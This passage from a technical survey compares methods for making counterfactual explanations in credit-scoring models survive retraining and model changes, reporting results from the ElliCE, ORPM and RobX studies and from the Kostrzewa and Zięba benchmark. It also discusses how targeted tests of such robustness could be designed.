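Turbal and colleagues tested counterfactuals on broader sets of models, which they made by retraining the network with new seeds, adding random noise to its weights, or pushing the weights step by step in directions that raised the training loss. They kept only models whose loss was within 10% of the base model's. A counterfactual counted as robust only if every model in the evaluation set assigned it the desired class, and they tuned each method separately for each test. The entries below are for neural networks and counterfactuals taken from the data. Each gives the share of robust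 counterfactuals and their straight-line distance from the original input.

| Dataset | Method | New seeds | Random noise | Loss-raising changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | ElliCE | 100% at 3.53 | 100% at 4.91 | 100% at 5.06 |
| | Interval certification | 100% at 4.00 | 100% at 5.67 | 96% at 5.70 |
| | T-Rex:NN | 83% at 3.12 | 1% at 3.07 | 0% at 2.77 |
| German Credit | ElliCE | 100% at 3.48 | 100% at 4.32 | 100% at 4.00 |
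| | Interval certification | 98% at 3.45 | 99% at 4.00 | 100% at 3.99 |
| | T-Rex:NN | 99% at 3.47 | 97% at 4.03 | 99% at 4.23 |
| COMPAS | ElliCE | 100% at 1.12 | 81% at 1.65 | 43% at 1.79 |
| | Interval certification | 100% at 1.20 | 100% at 1.92 | 78% at 2.31 |
| | T-Rex:NN | 42% at 0.72 | 0% at 0.63 | 0% at 0.60 |

Counterfactuals usually had the highest validity on retrained models. Turbal and colleagues conclude that retraining often reaches only a small and less diverse part of the Rashomon set. On COMPAS, more than half of ElliCE's counterfactuals failed under the loss-raising changes, which can fall outside its guarantee because they can alter layers that its analysis holds fixed. With a more heavily regularized Hessian, 99.8% of counterfactuals stayed valid under these changes, at a distance of 1.99.

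None of these tests uses targeted change in the strict sense. The loss-raising changes target the training loss rather than any applicant's counterfactual, so a model chosen to invalidate a particular applicant's counterfactual could do more damage to it at the same loss.

### A list of competing models

Some lenders will be choosing between a few specific models, perhaps a logistic regression, a neural network and a decision tree. Neither a radius nor an ellipsoid can describe such a set, because the models don't share the same parameters. Jabbari works with a finite list instead. The method, ORPM, fixes a budget $b$ for the cost and looks for

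$$\min_{x':\,c(x,x')\le b}\;\max_{i}\;\ell\bigl(h_i(x')\bigr),$$

where $h_1,\dots,h_n$ are the competing models. It starts by giving every model equal weight. In each round it finds the counterfactual with the lowest weighted loss, then increases the weight of the models that scored it poorly. For differentiable models it returns the average of the counterfactuals from all rounds.

If the losses are convex and lie between 0 and 1, and each round's search is exact, the average counterfactual's worst loss across the $n$ models after $T$ rounds is within $2\sqrt{\ln n/T}$ of the best possible. With 24 models and 200 rounds, the bound is 0.25. Reducing it to 0.005 would take about 500,000 rounds. In practice, with one dataset excluded, 200 rounds gave the same validity as 1,000 in 132 of 135 configurations.

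Without convexity, the theorem covers only a random choice among the rounds' counterfactuals. Suppose one model rejects applicants who take action A and approves those who take action B, while the other does the reverse. Choosing between A and B at random gives an even chance of approval under either model. But the applicant must take one action, and someone who sees which one she chose can still refuse her by using the model that rejects it.

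Requiring one action to satisfy every model can substantially reduce the share of applicants who succeed within a given budget. On German Credit, with 24 linear models and a budget of 2 (in standardized straight-line distance), an average of 92.5% of applicants could satisfy a single model. If applicants could use a different action for each model, 64.4% could satisfy all 24. A single action satisfied all 24 for 57.2% of applicants, and ORPM found one for 57.1%. Raising the budget to 5 increased ORPM's success rate to 99.7%.

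Decision trees conflicted more. With 12 trees and a budget of 2, 94.5% of applicants could satisfy every tree by taking a separate action for each, but only 53.4% could satisfy them all with a single action. Requiring a single action also widened the gap between age groups. On the Give Me Some Credit data with 12 trees and a budget of 1, the success rate for people under 40 was lower than for older people by an average of 6.7 percentage points for a single model, and by 29.5 points when one action had to satisfy all 12.

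Robustness to every model on a list also doesn't guarantee robustness to models outside it. Jabbari generated counterfactuals for 24 linear models, then tested them on 50 others drawn from the same ellipsoid around a central model. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that received the desired outcome from every model in the group.

| Dataset and budget | ORPM, listed | ORPM, unlisted | ElliCE, listed | ElliCE, unlisted |
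|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, 5 | 100% | 99% | 25.5% | 27% |
| COMPAS, 5 | 94% | 72.5% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, 50 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99% |

ElliCE looks for advice that works for every model in an ellipsoid, which is sometimes impossible within the budget. That may be why it did badly on German Credit. Where it succeeded, its advice usually worked for unlisted models too, while ORPM's advice failed completely on Give Me Some Credit. The choice of unlisted models also favours ElliCE, since an ellipsoid is the kind of set it was designed for.

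Jabbari also searched for the closest counterfactual that would get the desired outcome from all 12 neural networks in a list. At the larger budgets, the counterfactual succeeded on all 12 in 66% to 100% of cases, but it succeeded on all of 50 unlisted networks in at most 2%. Minimizing distance had again placed the counterfactual on a boundary, this time the boundary of the region where every listed network gives the desired outcome.

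### An aimed model against a random one

The closed form for the ellipsoid shows how much harder it is to withstand a deliberate choice of model than a random one. For a linear model with $p$ parameters, the worst model lowers the raw score by

$$\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\sqrt{x'^\top H^{-1}x'}.$$

Now draw a model uniformly from the same ellipsoid. After the rescaling that turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius $R=\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, the shift in the raw score is one coordinate of a random point in the ball, multiplied by $\sqrt{x'^\top H^{-1}x'}$. A single coordinate of a uniform point in a $p$-dimensional ball has variance $R^2/(p+2)$. The ratio is therefore

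$$\frac{\text{worst shift}}{\text{standard deviation of a random shift}}=\sqrt{p+2}.$$

The ratio is about 4.8 with 20 features and an intercept ($p=21$), and 10 with 98 parameters. It does not depend on the tolerance, the Hessian or the counterfactual, because they all cancel out.

Most random models therefore cause a shift much smaller than the worst one. When $p=21$, a margin 34% as large as the worst shift protects against 95% of uniformly drawn models, and a margin 47% as large protects against 99%.

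Suppose the loan applicant's lender uses a model with 21 parameters, and the worst model in the ellipsoid would lower her score by 0.05, the equivalent of £5,000 of income. If the shift in her score follows the same proportions, advice to earn about £57,400 instead of £55,000 would remain valid for 99% of randomly drawn models, and advice to earn £60,000 would remain valid for all of them. The extra £2,600 protects her against the remaining 1% of random models, or against someone who deliberately searches for one of them.

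On large datasets, retrained models usually lie much closer to the centre of the ellipsoid than models drawn uniformly from it would. If a logistic regression describes the data correctly, the difference in raw score for $x'$ between two models trained on separate samples of $n$ records has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2\,x'^\top H^{-1}x'/n}$, by standard large-sample theory. The worst shift in the ellipsoid is $\sqrt{\epsilon n}$ times this standard deviation, which is 10 standard deviations for 10,000 records and a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 0.01. If a lender keeps the same tolerance as its data grow, it will require a margin that ordinary retraining is less and less likely to use up.

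The extra distance that robustness requires varies widely. On HELOC, ElliCE's counterfactuals were 43% farther from the original input when they had to survive the loss-raising changes than when they had to survive new seeds. Marzari and colleagues compared interval certification with their own sampling method, APΔS, at the same radii. The certified counterfactuals were 11% farther from the original input than APΔS's on the credit data and 175% farther on the diabetes data. Certification improved survival after retraining only on the credit data, from 94% to 100%.

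For a lender concerned only with its next routine update, the worst-case guarantee is not worth the extra effort it requires of the applicant. It can be worthwhile if the lender has promised to honour its advice under any model it might adopt from a stated set, or if the applicant has reason to think that someone will choose the model with her case in mind. The guarantee holds in both cases, as long as the new model comes from the set.

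## Testing methods on changes they were not built for

Researchers usually test a method on updates of their own choosing. Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on models trained on data from a later period or another region. Marzari and colleagues tested APΔS on one network per dataset, retrained with extra records. Because the updates differ, a 95% survival rate in one of these tests may be weaker evidence of robustness than a 90% rate in the other. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore tested eight methods on the same refused applicants and the same changed models.

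### How the benchmark works

The benchmark uses four datasets: breast cancer (569 records, 30 features), diabetes (768 records, 8 features), wine quality (6,497 records, 11 features) and HELOC (8,291 records, 20 features). On each dataset, Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five base networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They set aside 10% of the records for later updates. They then gave each method 3,093 requests for advice and kept the resulting counterfactuals fixed while they changed the models.

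For each base network, they made 25 changed models for each of eight kinds of change, or 4,000 models across all the base networks. The last two columns show how much each kind of change affected predictions on test data, averaged over the four datasets.

| Kind of change | How they made it | Decisions changed | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Resample the training records with replacement | 4.92% | 0.039 |
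| Architecture | Use another width or depth | 4.69% | 0.038 |
| New seed | Start from other random weights | 4.57% | 0.036 |
| Label update | Flip a random 1%, 5% or 10% of training labels | 3.69% | 0.045 |
| Training settings | Change the optimizer, learning rate or weight decay | 3.10% | 0.028 |
| Added data | Add 25% to 100% of the reserve pool | 2.18% | 0.017 |
| Deleted data | Remove a random 1%, 5% or 10% of training records | 1.87% | 0.014 |
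| Parameter perturbation | Move the parameters in a random direction, by at most 0.001 to 0.05 each | 0.95% | 0.007 |

Label updates changed scores the most but ranked only fourth in how many decisions they changed, so an evaluator needs to measure both. Unlike parameter distance, both measures work when the new model has a different architecture.

Every kind of change except the new seed keeps the base network's starting weights, which isolates the effect of changes such as deleted data. But a lender that retrains on new data will often change the seed as well, and the benchmark has no models with both changes.

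Two of the methods are baselines not designed for robustness: a Wachter-style search and the nearest approved record. The six robust methods are BetaRCE, APΔS, RNCE, ROAR, RobX and RBR (Robust Bayesian Recourse). RBR samples points near the decision boundary and labels them with the current model. It describes the approved and refused points with two probability distributions, then searches for a counterfactual that still looks approved when those distributions shift in the most harmful way within a set limit.

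### How RobX works

Dutta and colleagues designed RobX for tree ensembles, but it needs only a model's scores, so it also works for neural networks. It draws $K$ random points $x_1,\dots,x_K$ around a candidate $x'$ and computes

$$\bar m-\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(m(x_i)-\bar m\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar m$ is the average score of the points. The candidate passes if the result is at least a threshold $\tau$.

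RobX starts from another method's counterfactual and returns it if it passes. Otherwise, it finds the nearest real records that pass and moves the counterfactual towards each in turn. Each step covers a fixed share of the remaining distance, and RobX stops moving towards a record at the first point that passes. It then returns the closest of these points.

Suppose the loan applicant's income is the only feature, the sampled incomes have a standard deviation of £1,000, and $\tau$ is 0.55. The nearest record that passes is that of a borrower on £70,000, and each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to £70,000. From £55,000 the search moves to £58,000, £60,400 and £62,320. The average scores are 0.53, 0.554 and 0.573, and the scores' standard deviation is 0.01 each time, so £62,320 is the first income to pass.

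Dutta and colleagues compared RobX with the simpler remedy of requiring a higher score from the base model. They started from counterfactuals found by FOCUS, a search for small feature changes. When they retrained on the other half of the HELOC training data, RobX raised survival from 29.5% to 100%, and the sum of feature changes rose from 0.21 to 1.52. Requiring a score of 0.75 from FOCUS alone gave 98.9% survival at a sum of 1.13, but most of those counterfactuals were outliers, with an average realism of −0.32 against 0.91 for RobX. On German Credit, the simpler remedy required larger changes than RobX. It needed a score of 0.99 and a sum of 2.57 to reach 97.7% survival, while RobX reached 96.5% at 2.18.

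The threshold matters a lot, and a suitable value depends on the dataset. Kostrzewa and Zięba computed the RobX score of every training record in the desired class, then used the median as a "balanced" threshold and the 90th percentile as a "robustness-first" one. These were about 0.74 and 0.89 on HELOC, and both were about 0.99 or higher on breast cancer. Therefore, even balanced RobX places its advice well inside the approved region.

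### Which methods held up

The table gives each method's average survival over all eight kinds of change, counting only counterfactuals that were valid for the base model. The number after "at" is the average change per feature, in median absolute deviations.

| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobX, robustness-first | 100% at 2.62 | 100% at 2.32 | 100% at 1.30 | 100% at 1.37 |
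| RobX, balanced | 99.9% at 1.92 | 100% at 1.36 | 99.9% at 0.80 | 100% at 0.96 |
| RNCE | 98.5% at 1.57 | 97.9% at 1.34 | 98.9% at 0.86 | 99.2% at 0.95 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% at 1.86 | 99.3% at 1.13 | 97.1% at 0.53 | 97.8% at 0.92 |
| ROAR | 94.9% at 1.23 | 93.2% at 1.31 | 93.1% at 0.41 | 92.7% at 0.48 |
| APΔS | 58.5% at 0.69 | 83.5% at 0.28 | 95.7% at 0.24 | 94.7% at 0.36 |
| RBR | 77.1% at 1.10 | 81.7% at 0.54 | 76.5% at 0.33 | 66.8% at 0.49 |
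| Nearest approved record | 94.8% at 1.55 | 85.9% at 1.20 | 82.0% at 0.72 | 83.1% at 0.86 |
| Wachter-style | 67.8% at 1.16 | 58.6% at 0.45 | 60.2% at 0.31 | 52.1% at 0.44 |

These averages would predict survival for a lender whose next update was equally likely to be any of the eight kinds, but few lenders are in that position. The averages can also hide large differences between kinds of update. On breast cancer, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived parameter perturbation, but only 16% survived a new architecture and 11% a new seed. The survival rate for RBR ranged from 62% under bootstrap retraining to 98% under parameter perturbation, and for the Wachter-style search from 50% under a new seed to 96% under parameter perturbation.

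Three methods were robust to every kind of change on every dataset. Survival was at least 99.4% for both versions of RobX, at least 95% for RNCE, and above 91% for BetaRCE.

They achieved this by recommending larger changes. On HELOC, switching from APΔS to balanced RobX raises average survival from 94.7% to 100% but makes the average change 2.6 times as large. The stricter RobX threshold increases the average change by another 43%, although survival could barely improve further.

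RNCE's certificate covers parameter changes of up to 0.005, which is far too little to explain why its counterfactuals survive retraining. The certificate seems to help mainly by rejecting records near the decision boundary. RNCE starts from real records, as the nearest approved record method does, but keeps only those that pass its certificate. On wine quality, this filter raised survival from 82.0% to 98.9% and distance by 19%. On HELOC, it raised survival from 83.1% to 99.2% and distance by 10%. Kostrzewa and Zięba caution that another way of retraining could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals without contradicting the guarantee.

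### Why APΔS did so differently across datasets

APΔS protects against random parameter changes within a radius that the user must choose. To set the radius, Kostrzewa and Zięba continued training ten copies of the base network, each for a single pass over records from the reserve pool, and used the largest change in any parameter.

This procedure gave a radius of about 0.0076 on breast cancer and just under 0.01 on diabetes. The number of training steps almost fully accounts for both values. At each step, the optimizer, Adam, usually moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate, which was 0.001 here. The breast cancer pool had 57 records, enough for eight batches, and the diabetes pool had enough for ten. The larger wine quality and HELOC pools allowed 82 and 104 steps, and their radii were between 0.034 and 0.050.

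A larger radius forces APΔS to leave more margin, which may be why its average survival was about 95% on wine quality and HELOC but much lower on the two small datasets. Survival on breast cancer may also have been lower because the networks separated the classes almost perfectly, with a balanced accuracy of 97% compared with 72% to 74% on the other datasets. When few records lie between the classes, many boundaries fit the data equally well, so a counterfactual close to one boundary can easily be on the wrong side of another.

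Kostrzewa and Zięba tested APΔS with a radius wide enough to cover retraining from scratch. On the breast cancer and diabetes datasets, they measured the parameter distance from each base network to ten networks trained with other starting weights and resampled data. This gave radii roughly 80 to 100 times the original values. With these radii, APΔS found no counterfactual in any of 30 attempts, made for five applicants on each of three base networks per dataset.

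Krishna and colleagues warn that robustness to random noise in the parameters does not guarantee that advice survives the removal of training records either.

### Advice that never arrives or never worked

The survival rates above leave out two kinds of failure. A method may return no counterfactual, or it may return one that even the base model refuses. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore report three rates. Coverage is the share of requests for which the method returns a counterfactual. Base validity is the share of returned counterfactuals that the base model approves. Empirical robustness is the average survival rate of those valid counterfactuals. They multiply the three to get end-to-end robustness:

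$$\text{end-to-end}=\text{coverage}\times\text{base validity}\times\text{empirical robustness}.$$

On the wine quality dataset, ROAR returned a counterfactual for every request, but the base model approved only 72.8% of them. Of those approved, 93.1% survived, so ROAR's end-to-end robustness is 1 × 0.728 × 0.931, or 67.8%. Its survival rate is 11 percentage points higher than that of the nearest approved record, but its end-to-end robustness is 14 points lower.

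On the breast cancer dataset, APΔS ran out of time on 9.6% of requests, which lowered its score from 58.5% to 53.1%. Its coverage averaged 90.4% across the five base networks, with a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points, which is possible only if one network accounts for most of the failures. An evaluator who had trained only one base network might have reported coverage near 100% or near 55%, depending on the seed. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore treat the base network as the unit of replication, even though each dataset provides tens of thousands of checks.

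End-to-end robustness shouldn't replace the separate rates. It gives the same score to an applicant who receives no advice and one who spends a year following advice that fails, although the second is worse off. Average distance also covers only valid counterfactuals, so it will look too low if a method fails mainly on applicants who need large changes.

The benchmark is also better for comparing methods than for assuring any one person that their advice will work. If a person's advice works on all 25 models trained with new seeds, their true chance of refusal could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

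### How far the ranking depends on the set-up

RobX did less well in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, a paper that shares two authors with the benchmark. Kostrzewa and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.5 upwards and used the lowest one that gave valid advice to everyone in a small validation sample. They then tested the advice on neural networks trained on entirely different records. Average survival was 77.0% on diabetes and 78.6% on HELOC. The highest threshold that passed the same check raised survival to 92.6% and 96.8%, but it more than doubled the distance. With logistic regression on HELOC, the higher threshold raised survival from 43.3% to 99.6%.

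Part of the shortfall on diabetes comes from how the survival rate is calculated. Only 87.3% of RobX's counterfactuals there were valid under the base model, and the survival rate appears to include the invalid ones. Among the valid ones, survival could have been as high as 88%.

RobX's results also depend on the size of the neighbourhood it samples, so each result applies only to the setting tested. When Stępka and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 and raised the sampling variance from 0.01 to 0.1, survival after bootstrap retraining on HELOC rose from 81.4% to 95.7%, but the sum of feature changes also rose, from 2.34 to 3.94.

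Stępka and colleagues also tested BetaRCE on types of model change it had not sampled. With one starting method, counterfactuals built to survive new seeds survived them 91.8% of the time, but survived bootstrap retraining only 80.5% of the time. Counterfactuals built for bootstrap retraining survived it 84.7% of the time, so most of the drop came from bootstrap retraining being harder to survive, rather than from the mismatch. With another starting method, counterfactuals built for new architectures survived new seeds more often (92.3%) than those built for new seeds (89.0%). Sampling a more varied set of models may have led BetaRCE to leave more margin.

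An evaluator must also keep the test models separate from the models a method used to find its counterfactuals, as Kostrzewa and Zięba did. Otherwise, Jabbari's closest joint counterfactuals would often look robust, although they almost never produced the desired outcome on all the new networks.

### What a targeted test would add

None of the eight kinds of change in the benchmark is targeted. Kostrzewa and Zięba chose the deleted records, the flipped labels and the directions of the parameter perturbations at random, so their results can't show how well any method would perform if someone chose the change after seeing the advice.

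Checking whether any of the 200 changed models rejects a given counterfactual could give a first indication from the existing results. On breast cancer, balanced RobX's counterfactuals have an average survival of 99.9%. Each is therefore rejected by about 0.2 models on average, so at most about a fifth of them could be rejected by at least one model. BetaRCE's average survival is 97.0%, or six rejections per counterfactual, so all of its counterfactuals could be rejected by at least one model.

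To test targeted change properly, researchers have to state who changes the model and what that person knows. A loan officer who picks one of 200 retrained models knows the advice each applicant received and how every model decides each case. A customer who plants false records may know only the advice she received and the decisions she can get by querying the model, while the lender's engineers can see everything.

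The test also has to limit how the person can change the model. Without limits, every method scores zero, by the impossibility theorem of Hamman and colleagues. Requiring the new model to agree with the old one on test records is too weak a limit. Useful limits restrict how the new model is produced, for example by allowing only ten deleted records or parameter changes of at most 0.01.

Within those limits, the evaluator searches for the most harmful model after fixing the advice. There are two ways to score the result. Let $\mathcal A$ be the set of allowed models and $x'_1,\dots,x'_n$ the counterfactuals, and let $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the model approves and 0 otherwise. The evaluator can compute

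$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{M\in\mathcal A}\mathbf 1[M(x'_i)\ge0.5]\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_{M\in\mathcal A}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[M(x'_i)\ge0.5].$$

The left-hand score uses a separate harmful model for each applicant, and the right-hand score uses the one model that harms the most applicants. Suppose there are 100 applicants and 100 allowed models, and each model rejects exactly one applicant, a different one for each model. The right-hand score and the average survival under a randomly chosen model are both 99%, but the left-hand score is 0%. Only the left-hand score is relevant if the concern is that someone will single out one applicant.

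Pawelczyk's search for harmful deletions is an example of the right-hand score. The search has full access to the training data and the counterfactuals, and it may delete up to 14 records. With 10,000 records, the greedy version would need about 140,000 refits, so the paper uses formulas and approximations to predict a deletion's effect. It then refits the model without the chosen records to check the actual damage. It also measures how far the new counterfactual lies from the old one, since people whose advice fails will need new advice.

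A search can prove that advice is not robust by finding a harmful model, but failing to find one does not prove that the advice is robust, because the search can miss the worst case. In some of Pawelczyk's experiments, the gradient-based search invalidated fewer counterfactuals when it deleted more records. If the limit is "at most $k$ deletions", the worst possible damage cannot shrink as $k$ grows, so the search must have missed deletions that do more damage. A certificate can reduce this uncertainty by proving that some counterfactuals are robust. If a search invalidates 30% of counterfactuals and a certificate covers 50%, the true left-hand score lies between 50% and 70%.

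The benchmark would need only modest additions to include such tests. Kostrzewa and Zięba could keep the same counterfactuals and limits but search for the most harmful deletions, label flips and parameter directions rather than draw them at random. The difference between the random and searched results would measure the effect of targeting, which comparisons between separate papers cannot isolate.

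The table matches common questions to a suitable test and to the claim that a good result would support.

| Evaluator's question | Notion of robustness | Test | Permissible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the advice survive our next routine retraining? | Probabilistic, for that retraining process | Retrain many times in the same way and test on models that the method never used, as Kostrzewa and Zięba did | "It survived this share of such retrainings", with coverage, base validity and distance |
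| Will it survive small random parameter changes? | Probabilistic, within a radius | Sample models within the radius, as APΔS does | "At this confidence, at least this share of models within the radius approve" |
| Will it survive every parameter change up to a limit? | Worst-case, within a radius | Certify with interval weights, as RNCE does | "No model with this architecture and within this radius refuses" |
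| Will every equally good model accept it? | Worst-case, over a Rashomon set or a list | Use the ellipsoid formula of Turbal and colleagues, or check each listed model | "Every model in this ellipsoid or on this list approves" |
| Could someone defeat it by choosing which records to delete? | Worst-case, within a deletion limit | Search for the most harmful deletions, as Pawelczyk does | "This search found no harmful set of at most $k$ deletions", or a guarantee if a certificate covers them all |
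| Could any similar model defeat it? | None is possible | None needed, by the theorem of Hamman and colleagues | "Yes" |
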